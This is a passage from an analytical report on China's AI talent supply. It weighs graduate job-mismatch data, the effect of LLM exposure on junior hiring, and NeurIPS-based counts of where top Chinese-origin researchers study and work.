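Low graduate unemployment would be another sign of a shortage, but China's young graduates have struggled in the job market. Caixin's *China's AI Jobs Boom While Top Graduates Take Fallback Roles* (2025) described highly educated graduates taking low-skilled sales and service jobs during the AI hiring boom. They may have had the wrong degrees for AI, so their difficulties are weak evidence about the demand for machine learning engineers.

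*How is AI reshaping the employment market?* (Zhang and Li, 2025) summarises research by Peking University and Zhaopin on this kind of mismatch in over 1.62 million pairs of applicants and jobs from January 2021 to July 2025. The researchers counted a pair as mismatched by education if the applicant had more education than the job required and the employer replied positively. The share of such pairs rose from 52.0% to 64.9%. The share mismatched by field, where the applicant's degree didn't suit the job, rose from 40.7% to 49.3%.

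The Peking University and Zhaopin team also looked at applications before employers had replied. About 40–45% went to posts below the applicant's level of education, with no clear trend. The increase therefore came from employers increasingly favouring overqualified people. In a severe shortage, employers would instead have to accept people with too little education. However, the data cover all occupations, and applicants with computing degrees had some of the lowest rates of educational mismatch.

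The study also compared occupations by how much large language models (LLMs) could affect their tasks. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, an occupation one standard deviation more exposed received 11.3 more applications per post than before, and employers answered a smaller share of them. Educational mismatch fell in these occupations relative to others. This may not be good news for applicants, because the study also found that the jobs had come to demand more complex skills. If an employer starts asking for a master's degree where a bachelor's used to be enough, an employee with a master's no longer counts as mismatched, even though the job is the same.

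### Too few specialists and too many juniors

A shortage and a surplus can exist together if employers want experienced engineers and doctoral researchers while most applicants are recent graduates. Wang Liang, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, told Xinhua that the most urgent needs were for basic researchers and for people who understand both AI and a particular industry. Universities don't necessarily produce either group. Fang (2025) complained in *Concerted efforts necessary to bridge AI talent gap* that AI courses lag behind industry and that rigid departments discourage work across subjects.

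Data on degrees support this explanation. Employers asked for a master's degree in 42.72% of Liepin's AI technical posts and a doctorate in 4.27%. In the education ministry's 2021 survey, only 9.3% of AI workers had a master's degree and 0.1% had a doctorate. Liepin's clients are probably more demanding than the average employer, but the difference is too large to dismiss. Chen Xiaobao, who develops large-model algorithms at a leading technology company, told China Daily that more than half of the team had doctorates and that candidates had to fit its research direction.

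The same data cast doubt on the five-million figure. If Liepin's shares held for the whole gap, about 210,000 of the missing workers would need a doctorate and 2.1 million a master's. The other 2.65 million posts would be open to people without a postgraduate degree, and it is hard to see how so many could stay empty when graduates are competing for work. Under CALSS's estimate of a 300,000-person gap, about 13,000 posts would need a doctorate, more than 13 times the number of people with doctorates in the survey. There could therefore be a severe shortage of researchers even if the total gap is that small.

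Data on experience are less clear. At the Chengdu start-up, about 80% of the 800 résumés, or some 640 per post, came from experienced people. General experience is evidently not scarce there, but the company wants people who have worked with prompts and AI agents, and perhaps few applicants have.

ShanghaiTech University's *China's Labor Market in AI Era* (2026) uses a much broader dataset of 743 million online job records from 2022 to April 2026. It scores each occupation's exposure by how much of its work an LLM could do, then measures how steeply hiring fell as exposure rose. The slope was −0.25 for posts requiring one to three years' experience and −0.05 for those requiring five to ten. It was −0.23 for posts at junior college level or below, −0.16 for bachelor's degrees and −0.11 for master's degrees. Among posts paying more than 12,000 yuan a month, hiring rose with exposure.

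These numbers cover accountants and copywriters as well as engineers, so they support the split between juniors and seniors only indirectly. ShanghaiTech's finding on algorithm jobs is more relevant. Algorithm hiring fell overall between 2023 and 2026. It grew slightly in large-model algorithms, AI products and robotics algorithms, but shrank in recommendation systems, risk control and SLAM, the technique robots use to map their surroundings. An engineer who spent ten years on recommendation systems may well be looking for work while a large-model team can't fill its openings.

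### AI tools and junior technical posts

Chinese researchers and recruiters increasingly suspect that AI is reducing demand for junior staff. In January 2026 Liepin reported surging demand for AI roles and fewer traditional entry-level office jobs, according to Caixin's *AI Skills Are No Longer Optional as Salary Gap Widens in China* (2026). ShanghaiTech tried to measure the effect by comparing occupations exposed to AI with on-site jobs that have little exposure, starting from late 2023. Relative to the on-site jobs, hiring in exposed occupations was 2.6% lower in 2024, 30.1% lower in 2025 and 16.9% lower in early 2026. Junior software jobs had some of the largest cumulative losses.

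The comparison probably overstates AI's effect. On-site jobs do not look like a stable control group, since ride-hailing drivers' share of postings rose by 0.45 percentage points while their advertised pay fell 26.5%. Technology companies had also started cutting costs before the period began. ShanghaiTech University warns that its evidence is descriptive and that online postings overrepresent office jobs and big cities.

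A fall in junior hiring can look like a shortage because it raises average advertised pay. If a company advertising 50 junior posts at 10,000 yuan a month and 50 senior posts at 20,000 drops half of the junior posts, its average advertised pay rises by 11%, even though the pay for each remaining post is unchanged. Java developers' share of postings fell by 0.24 percentage points, while their average advertised pay rose 14.8%, to 17,300 yuan a month. The ShanghaiTech study doesn't show that a fall in junior hiring caused this rise. It also classifies Java developers inconsistently, as a job that AI enhances in the summary and as one it may replace in a table in the full study.

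If employers do stop hiring juniors, the shortage of experienced engineers could get worse. ShanghaiTech found that newcomers used to learn on simple tasks that AI can now do, and that companies no longer want to pay for that training. Universities would then have to provide it, but they respond slowly. Changes in a major's popularity with applicants have almost no correlation with hiring demand four years later, when those students graduate.

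## What do data on leading researchers show about the shortage?

A severe shortage looks most plausible for researchers with doctorates, since employers ask for far more of them than the AI workforce has. MOHRSS added to the worry in 2020 by reporting that 78% of Chinese researchers who graduated in the United States had stayed there. The claim that China lacks top researchers and loses the ones it has is easier to test than an estimate of the national headcount, because these researchers publish under their own names and usually post their career histories online.

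### How MacroPolo counted

MacroPolo, the think tank of the Paulson Institute, built the best-known dataset before it closed in 2025. Its Global AI Talent Tracker uses authors at NeurIPS, a large and selective machine learning conference, to stand for the world's leading AI researchers. MacroPolo's *America’s Got AI Talent* (2020) presented the first results. The procedure is simple:

1. Take the papers that NeurIPS accepted in one year.
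2. Draw a random sample of their authors.
3. Record the country of each author's first degree and treat it as the country of origin.
4. Record where the author did graduate study.
5. Record the author's current employer and country of work.

Kaiming He, for example, earned a bachelor's degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing and a doctorate in Hong Kong, and is now a professor at MIT. The tracker would class him as a researcher of Chinese origin who works in the United States.

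MacroPolo used the location of the employer's headquarters for its chart of American institutions, but the researcher's own location for its chart of Chinese researchers. Kaiming He, for example, did his best-known work at Microsoft's research lab in Beijing, which is American by the first method and Chinese by the second.

The first edition covered NeurIPS 2019, which accepted 1,428 papers, and sampled 675 researchers. Chance could shift its shares by up to about four percentage points. The sample was a big improvement on a pilot study by MacroPolo (2019), which looked up 69 of the 1,087 authors with Chinese surnames at the 2018 conference. The second edition covered NeurIPS 2022, which accepted 2,671 papers, but MacroPolo's overview of the results doesn't give a sample size.

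MacroPolo called these authors "top-tier", meaning roughly the top 20%, which fits NeurIPS's acceptance rates of 21.6% in 2019 and 25.6% in 2022. But those rates cover only papers submitted to the conference, and most people who work in AI never submit one.

### Results from 2019 to 2025

According to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), the share of top-tier researchers who came from China rose from 29% in 2019 to 47% in 2022. More top-tier researchers were also working in China, although the United States was still the leading place of work. Top-tier researchers had become less mobile too, as the share working outside their country of origin fell 13 points to 42%.

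Two teams repeated the exercise for NeurIPS 2025. In March 2026, The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race* reported on a random sample of 600 papers with almost 4,000 authors. The newspaper traced their education using AI and manual searches, and found that 68% of those with a Chinese first degree had remained in China. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* gives this figure as "nearly 70 per cent".

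The larger count, Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, came out in September and continues MacroPolo's series. According to ifeng, it covered 10,280 of the 25,677 researchers who wrote the 5,823 papers at NeurIPS 2025. Stan (2026) explains in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that the data came from OpenReview, where researchers submit papers to NeurIPS and enter their own career histories. AI tools processed the histories and people checked the results.

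The table sets the editions side by side, with a range where two counts disagree.

| Share | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-tier researchers with a first degree from China | 29% | 46–47% | 51–57% |
| Top-tier researchers working in China | 11% | 27–28% | 37–41% |
| Top-tier researchers working in the United States | 59% | 42–46% | 32–34% |
| Researchers with a Chinese first degree who work in China | 34–37% | 57–58% | 68–69% |

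The Economist's shares for 2025 are lower than Carnegie's for both countries, perhaps because the newspaper kept people with incomplete histories in its total while Carnegie left them out. Carnegie's method could introduce bias, because researchers in some countries may fill in their profiles more fully than others, and a bigger sample doesn't correct for that. Still, both counts show a larger share of researchers working in China than in the United States in 2025, by five to seven percentage points. In 2022, China trailed by at least 14 points.

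The number of top researchers in the United States may have grown even as the country's share fell. NeurIPS accepted about four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019. If the number of authors grew at the same rate, the number working in the United States more than doubled, while the number working in China grew about fifteenfold.

### How press reports mix up the shares

In July 2026 two charts spread widely on Chinese social media, and many people concluded from them that China had overtaken the United States in AI overall. One showed where NeurIPS lead authors work, and the other showed MacroPolo's figure of 47% for China's share of top-tier researchers. Xi (2026), on the Chinese site Huxiu, pointed out that the 47% is the share who studied in China. In 2022 only 27–28% of top-tier researchers worked there.

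A chart in The Economist appears to count a different group again, lead authors. It shows 2,152 top researchers for China and 1,810 for the United States. The total for all countries is about 5,800, which is more people than the newspaper sampled but close to the number of accepted papers, so the chart probably counts one lead author per paper.

The share of Chinese-origin researchers who work in the United States has almost certainly fallen since 2022, although IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) reported that it had risen. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* cites a Paulson Institute estimate that 38% of top researchers at American organisations came from China. By Carnegie's count, Chinese-origin researchers and researchers working in the United States were equally large groups in 2022, at 46% each, so about 38%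 of Chinese-origin researchers were in the United States. In 2025, only 31% of them worked anywhere outside China.

The Carnegie Endowment reports that the share of America's top researchers who had studied in China rose by four percentage points. That rise is uncertain, since The Economist put the share at roughly 35% in 2025, below the 38% for 2022.

A web page called *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, which offers a "Version 3.0", is also unreliable. It reports that only 11% of top researchers educated in China still work there, down from 16% in 2019, but MacroPolo's own figure for 2019 was 34%. The real third edition is Carnegie's.

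### Who stays, who leaves and who comes back

In MacroPolo's 2019 data, 88% of the Chinese researchers who had done graduate study in the United States stayed to work there, a higher stay rate than the 78% in the MOHRSS report. Another 10% went back to China. Visa restrictions, prosecutions of Chinese scientists and pandemic travel bans then led many observers to expect an exodus.

In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) followed up on the original sample of 675 researchers. Of these, 100 were from China and doing research at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere, a loss of just over 2% a year. With only 100 people, the true stay rate could be anywhere from about 79% to 92%, but there was clearly no mass return to China.

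The ten who went back were unusually influential. Five became professors at leading universities, two took senior posts at large technology companies and two founded start-ups. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten, founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Headcounts don't reflect this influence, because they count Yang the same as a doctoral student with one accepted paper.

The Economist found more movement. Among Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad, 12% of the 2019 sample had returned to China, compared with 28% of the 2025 sample. Part of the rise may be because researchers who join secretive American labs and stop publishing drop out of the sample, while those who become professors in Beijing stay in it. Sheehan and Zhuang avoided this problem by following the same people whether they published or not, but everyone in their group was already established in America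 by 2019, so it excludes younger people, who may find it easier to leave.

Returning researchers explain only a small part of China's improvement. By 2025, about three-fifths of the researchers with Chinese first degrees had continued their studies in China. If 28% of the other two-fifths came back, returnees make up about 11 points of the 68% who work in China. At the 2019 return rate, they would have made up about 5 points. The share working in China has roughly doubled since 2019, rising by more than 30 points, and the higher return rate accounts for only about 6 of those points. Most of the rest must come from researchers who never left.

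Some of these people could still leave, because MacroPolo's data included graduate students. A doctoral student at Tsinghua presumably counts as working in China without having decided where to work. The numbers above imply that about 95% of those who continued their studies in China are there now. Tech Buzz China's *China AI Atlas* has a lower figure for people who have finished their doctorates. It covers 10,969 Chinese-affiliated researchers with OpenReview profiles who published at NeurIPS or two similar conferences, ICML and ICLR, between 2020 and 2025. Of those with Chinese doctorates, 79% are now in China. At that rate, the overall share who stay would be about 59% instead of 68%, although the two samples differ.

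The atlas also suggests a reason the share might rise. People who train abroad tend to return seven to ten years after their doctorate, and the largest cohorts finished much more recently than that. The sample has 164 people who finished in 2015 and 1,480 who finished in 2025.

### What a single conference leaves out

Using the same conference each time makes the editions comparable, but good work also appears elsewhere. Kaiming He's paper on deep residual learning, for example, came out at a computer vision conference. It is the most cited research of this century, according to ifeng, which cites *Nature*. MacroPolo warned in 2019 that a fuller picture would need other conferences, citation counts and machine learning contests.

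Rankings of institutions are especially sensitive to method, so the country totals are safer to use. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) analysed the affiliations on every accepted NeurIPS 2025 paper and named Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the main hubs. KrASIA reports that Tsinghua ranked first in their data and Google second. Carnegie ranks Peking University first, Tsinghua second and South Korea's KAIST third.

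The growth of NeurIPS is a more serious problem. Its acceptance rate has stayed near a quarter, but the 25,677 authors are presumably less exceptional, on average, than those at the much smaller 2019 conference. Part of China's gain in share could therefore come from competent researchers just below the very top. MacroPolo also looked at a narrower group, the top 2%, and in 2022 the United States was still "far and away" where most of them worked.

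A first degree is also an imperfect guide to nationality. Fei-Fei Li, who grew up in Sichuan and studied at Princeton as an undergraduate, would count as American. Cases like hers make China's share by origin too low, and foreigners who take a first degree in China make it too high. This matters little for the question of shortage, because place of study shows what Chinese universities supply better than nationality does.

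The Economist makes the strongest objection, which is that differences in publishing inflate China's share. Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, and Chinese companies tend to publish their models and methods, while much of America's best talent works in labs that publish little. Staff lists give some idea of who is missing from the conference data, though the evidence is mixed. Of 483 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5, a group that includes marketing and design staff, 15% had a Chinese degree. According to a leaked list, half of the first researchers at Meta's superintelligence lab came from China. None of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model had a degree from outside China.

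### What this means for the shortage

The tracker measures the supply of top researchers but has no data on demand for them, so it cannot show a shortage even in that small group. It covers few of the engineers who adapt and deploy models. If Carnegie's sample is representative, about 10,400 NeurIPS 2025 authors work in China, which is 0.2% of five million.

Whether China appears to lack top researchers depends heavily on how strictly "top" is defined. Digital Science, a data company, counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, ifeng reports, a lead of more than three to one. Nearly half of those in China are students. Among NeurIPS authors, China's lead is only 1.2 to one. In the AI 2000 list of highly cited scholars, the United States led by almost five to one at the end of 2021, with 1,146 people to China's 232. That list is now old, and it was already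 out of date when it appeared because citations take years to accumulate. China may well still have too few researchers of the very highest rank, but there is no longer much reason to think it has fewer good researchers than the United States, except in proportion to its population.

China still loses researchers. Carnegie reports a net loss of 1,729 in 2025, which is the number of people in the sample who took a first degree in China minus the number who work there. The figure therefore reflects moves made over whole careers rather than one year's emigration. The loss equals about 29% of the Chinese-origin researchers in the sample. The same calculation gives 41% for 2022 and 62% for 2019.

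Very few top-tier researchers move to China from abroad. Carnegie's figures imply that only 2–3% of those working in China took their first degree elsewhere, compared with about two-thirds of those in the United States. China therefore has to train nearly all its top researchers itself, and it has become very good at this. About 100 authors with first degrees from China had papers at NeurIPS in 2009 and nearly 1,000 did in 2019, according to MacroPolo (2019). By 2025 there were roughly 14,700.

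Emigration can't explain a shortage of millions. The net loss, scaled up from the sample to all authors, is about 4,300 people, which is less than 0.1% of a gap of five million and 1.4% of a gap of 300,000.
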